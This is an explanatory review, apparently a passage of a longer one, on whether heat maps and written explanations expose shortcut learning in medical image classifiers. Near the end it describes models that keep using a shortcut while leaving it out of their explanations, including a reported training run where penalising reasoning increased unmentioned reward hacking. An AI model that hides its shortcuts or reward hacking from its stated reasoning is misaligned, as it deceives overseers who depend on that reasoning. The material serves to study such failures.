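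This worst-case result doesn't show that trained medical classifiers often behave like model B, and these methods may still work well for restricted kinds of model, such as linear ones. Completeness also still holds, so the map correctly divides up the difference between the model's outputs for the X-ray and for a black image, but most reviewers have a different question in mind. The proof doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which doesn't satisfy completeness, but that doesn't show that Grad-CAM avoids the problem.

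Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then answering it by running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. For the hospital-marker classifier, a developer could erase the marker from a few hundred Mount Sinai X-rays, paste it into a few hundred from elsewhere, and record how the pneumonia scores change. This measures the marker's influence without a heat map, but somebody has to suspect the marker first. A heat map can be a good source of such suspicions, as it was for the doctors and nurses. The edited X-rays also have to look real, or the developer will be measuring the effect of bad editing.

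## Why a heat map on the right region does not show that a classifier is sound

A heat map can pass every test of faithfulness and mark the lung on a chest X-ray, yet leave a reviewer unsure whether the classifier is sound, because it shows only where the evidence is. The same red area can cover inflamed lung, a chest drain and the faint grain of one hospital's scanner, and only the inflammation is a good reason to report pneumonia.

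### The right place and the wrong feature

Doctors look for glaucoma at the optic disc, the round spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The disc has a paler cup in its centre. A cup that takes up much of the disc is a warning sign, but the size of the disc alone is not. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 1,345 eye photographs, and the classifiers' heat maps highlighted the disc, as they should. A classifier given only the disc reached an AUC of 0.78, while one given everything except the disc did little better than guessing (0.58).

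The team then enlarged the visible patch around the disc for one diagnosis and left it unchanged for the other. The disc-only classifier's AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, so it was apparently sorting the photographs by the size of the patch. This classifier was trained only on cut-out discs, whose outlines are unusually conspicuous, so the result doesn't prove that a classifier trained on whole photographs relies on disc size. But a heat map can't show whether it does, because the map would mark the disc in either case.

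Radiologists may not agree on what a marked area contains. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists heat maps for 20 lung CT scans and asked them to describe the marked areas as they would in an ordinary report. The radiologists described 41 separate areas and agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of them. Free text probably made disagreement more likely, though the team merged words with the same meaning. The classifier had called three of the benign scans malignant. For these, the radiologists used words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than for the other benign scans, so the maps gave them little reason to reject the false alarms.

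### Scoring maps against radiologists' outlines

Researchers often score a heat map by how well it matches an expert's outline of the disease. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that such scores measure plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of 312 papers that introduced new methods of explainable AI (XAI). Of the 181 papers with a numerical evaluation, 62 measured plausibility, making it the most common of twelve criteria.

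Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren and Pranav Rajpurkar led a study of this kind on chest X-rays, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* summarises it as showing that heat maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease. The team compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on ten findings such as an enlarged heart, lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three others outlined the same findings independently, to show how well a person could do. The main measure was

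overlap = area inside both the map and the outline ÷ area inside either

The team also reported a hit rate, the share of X-rays on which the map's hottest point fell inside the outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap was on average 24.0% worse than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2% worse. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation and partial collapse of the lung.

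The coarse grid behind Grad-CAM could produce much of this gap. A lesion 2 cm square inside a hot patch 5 cm square has an overlap of 4/25, or 0.16, even if the classifier used only the lesion. The maps scored worst on small findings and on findings with complicated shapes. The outlines are also uncertain, since the second group of radiologists did not average more than 0.72 on any finding.

The result for tubes, pacemakers and other devices is harder to interpret. The classifier detected these with an AUC of 0.97, yet the hottest point on the map landed on the device in only 36% of X-rays. The classifier may have inferred the device from other signs that the patient was very ill, or the map may have missed a thin tube that the classifier used. Saporta's team acknowledge that a poor match can come from the classifier, the heat-map method or both, and that they can't tell which from their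 data. A good match is just as ambiguous, because it can come from a shortcut inside the outline or from a method that highlights the organ whatever the classifier used. The score also depends on the evaluator's choice of metric, according to *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026).

### How much a plausible map should reassure a reviewer

A plausible map is still some evidence that a classifier is sound, provided that sound classifiers produce plausible maps more often than unsound ones do. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the difference. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 candidate classifiers, 200 of them unsound, and 90% of the sound ones produce a plausible map. The table compares two invented rates at which the unsound ones produce a plausible map.

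| | 60% of unsound classifiers have a plausible map | 5% of unsound classifiers have a plausible map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, plausible map | 720 | 720 |
| Unsound, plausible map | 120 | 10 |
| **Risk of unsoundness after a plausible map** | 120/840 = 14% | 10/730 = 1.4% |
| Sound, implausible map | 80 | 80 |
| Unsound, implausible map | 80 | 190 |
| **Risk of unsoundness after an implausible map** | 80/160 = 50% | 190/270 = 70% |

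At the 60% rate, a plausible map lowers the risk only from 20% to about 14%, while an implausible map raises it to 50%. Even a mediocre method is therefore more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out.

Looking at more maps may not help much. Ten plausible maps would cut the risk that the classifier is unsound to about 0.4% if each were independent evidence. But they all come from the same classifier and the same method, and a method that highlights the lung for one patient will probably highlight it for the next. Choosing a method because its maps look plausible makes a plausible map even weaker evidence. If a developer finds a method that gives plausible maps for 98% of sound classifiers and 95% of unsound ones, a plausible map lowers the risk only from 20% to 19.5%.

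So a reviewer needs to know how often unsound classifiers produce plausible maps. The answer seems to depend heavily on the kind of shortcut.

### COVID-19 classifiers and the corners of the X-ray

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied a case in which heat maps helped expose the fault. They suspected that published COVID-19 classifiers had learned an extreme version of the hospital shortcut from X-rays that came from one collection for infected patients and another for everyone else. They built classifiers in the same way and eventually audited hundreds of them on thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

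According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the three researchers worked, accuracy fell by half on X-rays from an outside source. The heat maps suggested why, as they highlighted left/right markers, image corners and the diaphragm, sometimes with the lungs and sometimes instead of them.

The team had therefore suspected a shortcut from the start. The outside X-rays had already revealed the failure, and the maps helped to identify its cause. Janizek also warned that a classifier might seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that individual explanations may not reveal a shortcut that a model uses consistently, and proposes a table that summarises heat maps by image region. For the hospital-marker classifier, such a table could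 show how much of the heat falls on the marker across several hundred patients.

### Shortcuts the reviewer does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested reviewers who have no such suspicion. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background in training images as shortcuts, each tied to one category. For example, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a classifier had learned a shortcut, they added that shortcut to images the classifier had put in other categories. They counted the classifier as unsound if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's category, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three shortcuts.

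The team scored the similarity of heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar and 0.2 to 0.4 weakly similar. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from the unsound classifier scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. An engineer who suspected the tag and tested tagged X-rays would probably have found the fault. None of the four heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur.

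But the maps also highlighted the tag when the classifier did not use it. Maps from the sound classifier scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal map. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that conspicuous features drive explanations whether or not they are informative for the task. A heat map that highlights a marker is therefore only a reason to test the marker's influence.

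An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where the map can't highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from sound and unsound classifiers on such X-rays and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. The evidence for this is good for guided backpropagation, where the two classifiers' maps had a similarity of 0.75. It is weaker for the other three methods, whose maps differed more, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods can detect an unknown shortcut. However, a reviewer usually has no sound version of the classifier for comparison, so a difference between the maps helps only if the unsound classifier's map looks wrong on its own.

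Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for an unsound classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heat maps, so the maps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The warning changed neither median. The median fell to 2 only when people were warned and also saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a classifier responds to a feature that the user names in advance.

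### Better maps without better performance

Some developers train a classifier to ignore everything outside an expert's outline. If heat maps were a good guide to soundness, this training should improve the maps and the classifier's performance on new data together. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether the two improve together.

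One of their tasks was to detect pneumonia in X-rays that technicians had taken either from the front or from the back. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test most came from the other. A classifier that had learned to recognise the view would do worse than guessing. These are the results for four of the six training methods, with overlap measured against boxes around the pneumonia:

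| Training method | AUC | Overlap (plain gradients) | Overlap (integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalise gradients outside the box. ActDiff penalises the network when scrambling the pixels outside the box changes its internal representation of the image. ActDiff produced the best classifier in the table, but its maps matched the boxes less well than those from ordinary training. A reviewer who chose by heat map would have picked GradMask, which produced the best maps but a classifier no better than chance.

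The pattern was less stark when the task was to detect an enlarged heart and the shortcut was the hospital. GradMask and ActDiff both improved the maps and raised the AUC slightly, from 0.70 to 0.74 and 0.73 respectively. But scrambling the edges of the training images gave the highest AUC, 0.77, with no consistent improvement in the maps. Maps and performance improved together in artificial images whose shortcut was a small box in one corner. That makes sense, because the box is confined to one place, whereas the direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the shoulders, torso and lungs.

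Viviano and colleagues used small training sets and deliberately extreme shortcuts, and they don't claim that heat maps and performance are never related. The overlaps in the pneumonia task are also so low that the heat-map methods may have been at fault. Still, the team began by assuming that heat maps could diagnose this kind of failure and came to doubt it.

### Hiding the lungs

A more direct test is to hide the organ and see whether the classifier still works. Sourget and colleagues did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They removed a rectangle containing the lungs from each X-ray, then trained classifiers for five conditions on what remained. Those classifiers still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.72 and 0.60.

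A radiology resident with five years' experience also read some of the X-rays without lungs and found 2 of the 35 instances of the conditions in them. One was an enlarged heart in an image where the heart was still visible.

This shows that the rest of the image contains usable information, but an ordinary classifier might not use it. The team therefore also tested classifiers it had trained on complete X-rays. For all five conditions, these did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. This is strong evidence that they relied on the area around the lungs, though it has the usual weakness that the classifiers had never seen X-rays with parts removed.

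Some of the information outside the lungs may be medically relevant. Fluid collects around the lungs, so a tight mask can leave part of it visible, and a patient may show other signs of illness. But the classifiers trained without the lungs did badly on American X-rays, with an AUC of 0.58 for fluid and 0.52 for pneumonia, so most of what they had learned was specific to the Spanish data. Classifiers trained on complete X-rays also did worse on the American X-rays than on the Spanish ones, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.62.

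### Which shortcuts a heat map can reveal

A reviewer is most likely to notice a recognisable shortcut with its own location, such as a text marker or an image corner. Sourget and colleagues also found heat on pacemakers when a classifier reported an enlarged heart. The heart was highlighted too, so a reviewer checking only for heat on the heart could have passed the map.

Scanner noise isn't tied to any one part of an image, and Sourget and colleagues warn that a heat map of a single image may not show it. Their maps also marked the edges of X-rays without lungs, for no reason they could find. A reviewer might well dismiss such marks as flaws in the map.

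A classifier's use of patient demographics can be just as hard to see on a heat map. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied models that identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans. Radiologists perform at chance on this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, and covering the areas that heat maps highlighted reduced the models' ability but did not remove it. If a disease is more common in one group in the training data, a classifier could use race as a shortcut without a reviewer being able to tell from the heat map.

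Some demographic cues do have a location. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that in heart MRI scans, Grad-CAM highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts, and that models could still identify race after the researchers removed the heart from the images. A reviewer would see heat in the wrong place but would have no obvious way to connect it with race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes how to make that connection by comparing a disease classifier's maps with those of a model that predicts the demographic trait. The same researchers had earlier used such comparisons to show that Alzheimer's classifiers relied on sex and race. Reviewers can make the comparison without recognising the cue, but someone has to choose which trait to test.

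### Whether plausibility should be a target

Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop choosing or tuning explanation methods for plausibility. They warn that favoring plausibility can hide a classifier's faults and lead doctors to accept more wrong outputs. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and a more plausible explanation method leads doctors to accept a further 5% of its outputs. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a tenth of the newly accepted outputs are wrong, so doctors accept wrong outputs in another 0.5% of cases.

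They also prove that such explanations can't make a doctor and a classifier together more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose the doctor is right 80% of the time and the classifier 90%. If the doctor accepts half of the outputs, without any tendency to pick the right ones, their joint accuracy is 85%. To beat a classifier that is more accurate than the doctor, the doctor has to accept right outputs sufficiently more often than wrong ones:

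$$a_r > \frac{h(1-m)}{m(1-h)}\,a_w + \frac{m-h}{m(1-h)}$$

Here $h$ and $m$ are the accuracies of the doctor and the classifier, and $a_r$ and $a_w$ are the shares of right and wrong outputs that the doctor accepts. If the doctor is 80% accurate and the classifier 90%, a doctor who accepts 40% of the wrong outputs must accept more than 73% of the right ones. A doctor who accepts 90% of the wrong ones must accept nearly 96% of the right ones. The formula assumes that the doctor is equally accurate on the cases the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. In practice some cases are hard for both, so the share of right outputs the doctor must accept is probably higher.

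Jin and colleagues object to changing the explanation method while the classifier stays the same. They do not object to training a classifier to use medically sensible features, which may make its explanations more plausible as a side effect. This distinction is sound, but Viviano and colleagues' results suggest that such training is also unreliable. On the pneumonia task, training with Right for the Right Reasons barely improved on ordinary training.

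The opposing view is that people can't use an explanation they don't understand. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be intelligible to be useful, and plausible to be intelligible. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) goes further and calls plausibility necessary for every purpose of explanation. On this view, a clinician with two minutes per scan gains nothing from a heat map of scattered dots, even if the map is faithful to the classifier.

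Jin and colleagues accept that plausible features help people understand an explanation, but deny that they are necessary. In their example, a classifier distinguishes bees from flies, and its heat map marks features that people wouldn't choose. A text label describing those features makes the explanation easier to follow without making the features more plausible. Similarly, if a heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray, a label identifying the hospital's marker there makes the map clear. The marker is still an implausible reason to diagnose pneumonia, and the clinician needs to know that.

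This answers the claim that plausibility is necessary, at least for shortcuts somebody can name. It doesn't help with scanner noise, where a faithful explanation may be unintelligible to everyone. A clinician can do little with such an explanation, though a developer could treat it as a reason to investigate before release.

Jin and colleagues would still let researchers measure plausibility to check something else, such as whether maps are more plausible when the classifier is right. An evaluator could ask radiologists to rate maps for correct and incorrect outputs, without telling them which were which. If both sets get the same ratings, the maps don't help clinicians decide which outputs to reject.

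## Written explanations from models that read medical images

A written explanation can name a feature that a heat map only locates. A red patch on a heat map might cover an opacity, a chest drain or image noise from the scanner, while the phrase "opacity in the right lower lung" specifies which one is meant. But the model learned to write such phrases from radiologists, who had looked at the lung, and it may have reached its diagnosis some other way.

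### How a model writes a diagnosis

A vision-language model joins an image network to a language model. The image network turns an X-ray into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the image, the question and the text it has already written to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model produces both a diagnosis, such as "pneumonia", and an explanation, such as "opacity", in this way, and nothing in the design ensures that the explanation describes how the model reached the diagnosis.

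Developers can adapt such a model to radiology by training it on X-rays and the reports that radiologists wrote about them. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\ \text{image})$$

where $x_i$ is the *i*-th token of the radiologist's report. The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the radiologist's next word. It has no term for what the model used to reach the diagnosis.

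Suppose the hospital-marker classifier also wrote reports. Most reports of pneumonia in its training data mention an opacity, and none mentions the marker. Writing "opacity" after "pneumonia" therefore lowers its loss, and writing "the marker in the corner" would raise it, even if the model diagnosed pneumonia from the marker. A model that diagnosed from the lung would learn to write the same sentence. If the sentence gives the correct side and lobe, that is some evidence that the model used the lung to write it, but the model could still have used the marker to make the diagnosis.

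### Explanations written before and after the answer

If a model writes its explanation after its answer, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. It may still be accurate, since the same network produced both from the same image, but it may also just be the wording that usually follows an answer like "pneumonia".

If the model writes its reasoning first, its answer can depend on that reasoning, because the model processes its own text when it computes the answer. But the model also uses the image directly, so the marker could settle the diagnosis regardless of the reasoning. A developer can check by changing "opacity in the right lower lung" to "both lungs are clear" and letting the model continue from there. If it still answers "pneumonia", the answer didn't depend on that sentence. If the answer changes, the text mattered, but the marker may have led the model to write that text,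 so the developer needs a separate test of how the image affects the text.

### Deleting the cited findings

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the findings that models cite affect their answers. They gave six language models 150 questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. The questions were text only, so this was not a test of image reading. Two of the models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, specialise in medicine, and none of the six is a leading model by late 2026. Each model had to write its reasoning, list the clinical concepts behind its answer and choose one of five options. The team then deleted the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked again:

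causal faithfulness score = cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer ÷ all cited concepts

One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts. Deleting the facial features did not change the answer, but deleting the heart defect did. Three of the five deletions changed the answer, so the explanation scored 0.6. Two of those three concepts, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, were the model's own conclusions. The paper's summary of the case lists neither as a finding, so it is unclear what the team deleted for these two.

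Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when deleted. The share was highest for anatomy (31.8%), followed by treatments (31.1%), diagnostic tests (26.1%), pathology (21.2%) and symptoms (19.2%). The anatomy figure comes from only 170 concepts and the symptom figure from only 156.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the answers change anyway. Bolla and colleagues describe no such control for the deletion test, but they did ask every question ten times and also tried three rewordings of each. Their figures allow a rough comparison:

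| Model | Answer differs when the question is repeated | Answer changes when the question is reworded | Answer changes when a cited concept is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For GLM-4.7, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, a supposedly harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept that the model had called important. The comparison is imperfect, because rewording alters the whole question and the program that did the rewording may have changed a clinical detail. Still, some of the 23.3% is probably instability. The evidence that cited concepts mattered is stronger for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma.

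Deletion tests can also give a faithful explanation a low score. Suppose a model adds one point for each finding that suggests pneumonia and diagnoses it at 2.5 points or more. A patient has four such findings, and the model cites all four. Deleting any one leaves 3 points, so the diagnosis stands and the explanation scores 0, even though every cited finding contributed. If another patient has three findings and the model cites all three, deleting any one leaves 2 points, so the diagnosis changes and the explanation scores 1. The two explanations are equally faithful, but their scores differ because the second patient was closer to the threshold.

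### Why accuracy and consistency did not predict faithfulness

The models' correct answers had a lower average score (0.212) than their incorrect ones (0.398). Models that repeated the same answer more consistently also tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.466. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many right answers through shortcuts and then rationalise them in clinical language. They compare this to a student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium, and who does well in exams until a case depends on the heart tracing. Such a shortcut gives the same answer every time, so checking for consistency can't reveal it.

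That may well happen, but the scores would show much the same pattern without it. Easy questions tend to contain several findings that point to the same answer, so models answer them correctly and consistently, and keep the answer when one finding is deleted. Unstable answers change more often after a deletion, even if the deleted concept was irrelevant. MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, which fits both accounts. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort the score and suggest deleting several concepts at once, which would help distinguish the two accounts.

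Agreement between models is also a poor guide. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. When a model answered the same question again, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%, so much of the disagreement between models may be different wording for the same concept.

### Removing or swapping the image

A researcher can remove a finding from a text question by deleting its name. With an X-ray, the simplest equivalent is to withhold the whole image. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten vision-language models to predict what would happen if they received or lost an input, then made the change. None of the tasks was medical. The models identified film genres from a plot summary and a poster, solved two kinds of mathematical problem shown both as text and as a picture, and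 answered questions about driving scenes from several cameras.

In one test, a model received only part of the input, such as a film's plot summary. It gave its answer and predicted what it would answer if it also had the poster. It then received both. In the median setting, the answer changed for 70.1% of films, while the median rate of predicted changes was at most 9.6% on any task. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two nothing changed.

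The 70.1% is a strict measure because it counts adding or dropping a single genre as a change. The prompt also told the models that they could repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the team removed this hint for two models, the median predicted rate on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings, actual changes still exceeded predictions in 52 of 64 settings. So the models did underestimate the effect of the missing input, but by an amount that depended on the prompt's wording.

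The team also gave the models both inputs and asked them which answer each would have supported alone. The models' explanations implied that the plot summary alone would have given the same answer as both inputs together for 48.8% of films, but it did so for 25.5%. Neither input alone reproduced the joint answer for 38% of films, but the models' explanations implied this for 14.3%.

If radiology models behave similarly, a model that receives an X-ray and a note saying "fever and cough" could be wrong about how much its diagnosis depends on each. Withholding the X-ray is a crude way to check, because the model may refuse to answer when given unusual input, or answer as if nothing were missing. Javadov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Asadi and others in which models gave detailed descriptions of images they had not received.

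Swapping in another real X-ray keeps the input ordinary. For a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia, a developer could keep the note and substitute a Mount Sinai X-ray with clear lungs. If the model still writes "opacity in the right lower lung", that phrase doesn't describe the X-ray. If the phrase disappears but the diagnosis stays, the model detected the change in the lung but based its diagnosis on something else, perhaps the note or the hospital's marker on the X-ray. Repeating the test with the same note and a clear X-ray from another hospital would help show which of the two it was.

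### Explaining a prognosis when tests are missing

In some systems, one model makes the prediction, an attribution method scores how much each input contributed, and a language model turns the table of scores into prose. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) examined a system of this kind that predicted whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Its inputs included measurements taken from MRI and PET scans, but not the scans themselves.

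Kamalov took 307 patients with complete records, hid up to four kinds of test result and compared five ways of handling the missing results. The simplest fills in the average value, but the predictive model then uses that average as if it were the patient's own result, and the attribution method can give it credit. Suppose cognition contributes 0.20 to a prediction, MRI 0.10 and a PET scan that never took place another 0.10. A quarter of the credit then goes to a scan the patient never had. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution. It averaged between 12% and 23% of the total credit, depending on how the system handled the missing results, and reached 28% to 45% when all four kinds of test were missing.

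Missing tests got exactly zero credit when average values filled the gaps and the attribution method also measured credit relative to an average patient. This setting appeared to remove the problem, but the zero was an artefact of the reference point, much like the failure of integrated gradients to highlight black pixels. When credit was measured relative to a sample of real patients, missing tests in the same system got 17.8% of it.

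Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports. The three open-weight models acknowledged 48% of the missing tests when the prompt did not name them and 88% when it did. Naming the tests also reduced the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence, from about 2% to 0.1%. When the tests were not named, the largest of the three models had the highest rate of such claims (4.4%, against 0.6% for the smallest) because it wrote more specific reports. More specific reports are also likely to be more convincing.

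As a side effect of the prompt, the open-weight models sometimes reported a test as missing when the patient had already had it, most often when nothing was missing. A fixed template with a field for missing tests, which the model could fill with "none", eliminated this error.

Clinicians may want to know whether ordering a missing test would change the prognosis. Kamalov could check statements about this by restoring the hidden result and seeing whether the predicted risk changed by at least 10 percentage points. With the template, the open-weight models were right 41% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 82% of the time. When a program checked each statement and returned the wrong ones for revision, accuracy rose to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

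Those last figures are less useful than they look, because the program checked the statements against the restored results, which a clinic doesn't have for a test nobody has done. They also compare poorly with always writing "the test would not change the assessment". Across all the prompting methods, restoring a test moved the risk by that much in 26% of the cases the open-weight models discussed and 17% of Sonnet's, so that answer would have been right about 74% and 83% of the time.

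Checking also failed to make the open-weight models more accurate about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. About 87% of these statements agreed with the attribution table without checking and 88% with it. The checking program had recognised only 120 statements about the direction or ranking of factors in a sample where a language-model judge found 8,615 about direction. The share of reports with an error about direction fell from 57% to 42% with checking, but mainly because the checked reports were shorter. Sonnet contradicted the table only twice in 4,228 statements, but an accurate description of the table isn't faithful to the evidence if the table assigns influence to a PET scan that doesn't exist.

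### The trade-off between faithful and human-like text

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for explaining a classifier that takes an image and text as input but can't write. The system gives the classifier's internal representation of the input to GPT-2, a small language model, which writes the explanation. To try to make GPT-2's explanations faithful, the researchers trained it on more than human explanations.

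In the basic version, GPT-2 only learns to imitate explanations that people wrote. The full version adds a copy of the classifier's last layers, which must recover the classifier's output from GPT-2's explanation. Training also replaces internal values in both the classifier and the copy with values produced by a different input, and the two must then change their outputs in the same way. This is stricter than matching ordinary outputs, which two networks can do through different internal calculations.

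The team measured plausibility by word overlap with human explanations, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score, from 0 to 100, combines two percentages. One is how often the explainer produces a usable answer after a change that should flip the classifier's output, and the other is how well those answers match the classifier's. Three of the twelve combinations of classifier and task show how much the trade-off varied:

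| Classifier and task | Faithfulness: imitation only | Faithfulness: full training | Word overlap: imitation only | Word overlap: full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT, questions about photographs | 11.4 | 40.2 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| FLAVA, questions about photographs | 41.5 | 44.9 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| CLIP+MFB, offensive memes | 18.2 | 52.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VisualBERT's explanations became much more faithful but much less human-like in wording. FLAVA's lost even more of the human-like wording and became barely more faithful. The meme classifier's score rose without an apparent trade-off because usable answers became more common (50% instead of 10%), but the match between those answers and the classifier's fell from 83 to 55.

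In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a photograph showed a storm. The imitation-only version's explanation mentioned the sky above the clouds and resembled the human explanation. The full version's explanation was "yes because it is black and white". If that was the classifier's actual reason, the explanation exposes a shortcut that the more plausible one would have hidden. But the faithfulness score depends on whether the explanation leads to the same answer as the classifier, so a wrong reason that leads to that answer can still score well. Converting colour photographs to black and white and asking the classifier again would test the stated reason directly.

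### Training the text to look right

Penalising a model for mentioning "the marker in the corner" when it explains a pneumonia diagnosis can train it to keep using the marker but leave it out of the explanation. Suppose the model gets one point for a correct diagnosis and loses 0.1 for mentioning the marker. It is right 93% of the time if it uses the marker and 80% if it uses only the lungs. On average, it scores 0.83 if it uses the marker and says so, 0.80 if it uses only the lungs, and 0.93 if it uses the marker without mentioning it. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it applies only when the model mentions the marker.

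Google saw a similar result when it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the details. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

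In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the original run. The comparable run was small, separate from any production model, and didn't involve medical images. But the incentive would be the same for a radiology model whose developer rewards explanations that radiologists like.

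Some developers therefore reward only the outcome. A researcher speaking in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* recommends putting "as little selection pressure on the chain-of-thought as possible", where the chain-of-thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researcher concedes that earlier supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example texts, does put some pressure on it. Training on radiologists' reports is supervised training of this kind, so a radiology model can learn to leave out the marker before anyone penalises what it writes.

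## How explanations sway people who decide whether to release a model

An explanation that leaves out the hospital marker does harm only when somebody relies on it. The first people to rely on it are usually those who decide whether to release the model, and they judge the model as a whole, often from a handful of examples. Four experiments published between 2016 and 2020 put people in roughly that position. Two used photographs of animals, and the other two were about income and bail and didn't involve images. None used medical images or included people who approve medical products.

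### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a bad classifier to see whether explanations would expose it. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

The explanations came from LIME, a method the same paper introduced. LIME cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to altered images closer to the original. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. In a photo of a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, those patches showed snow.

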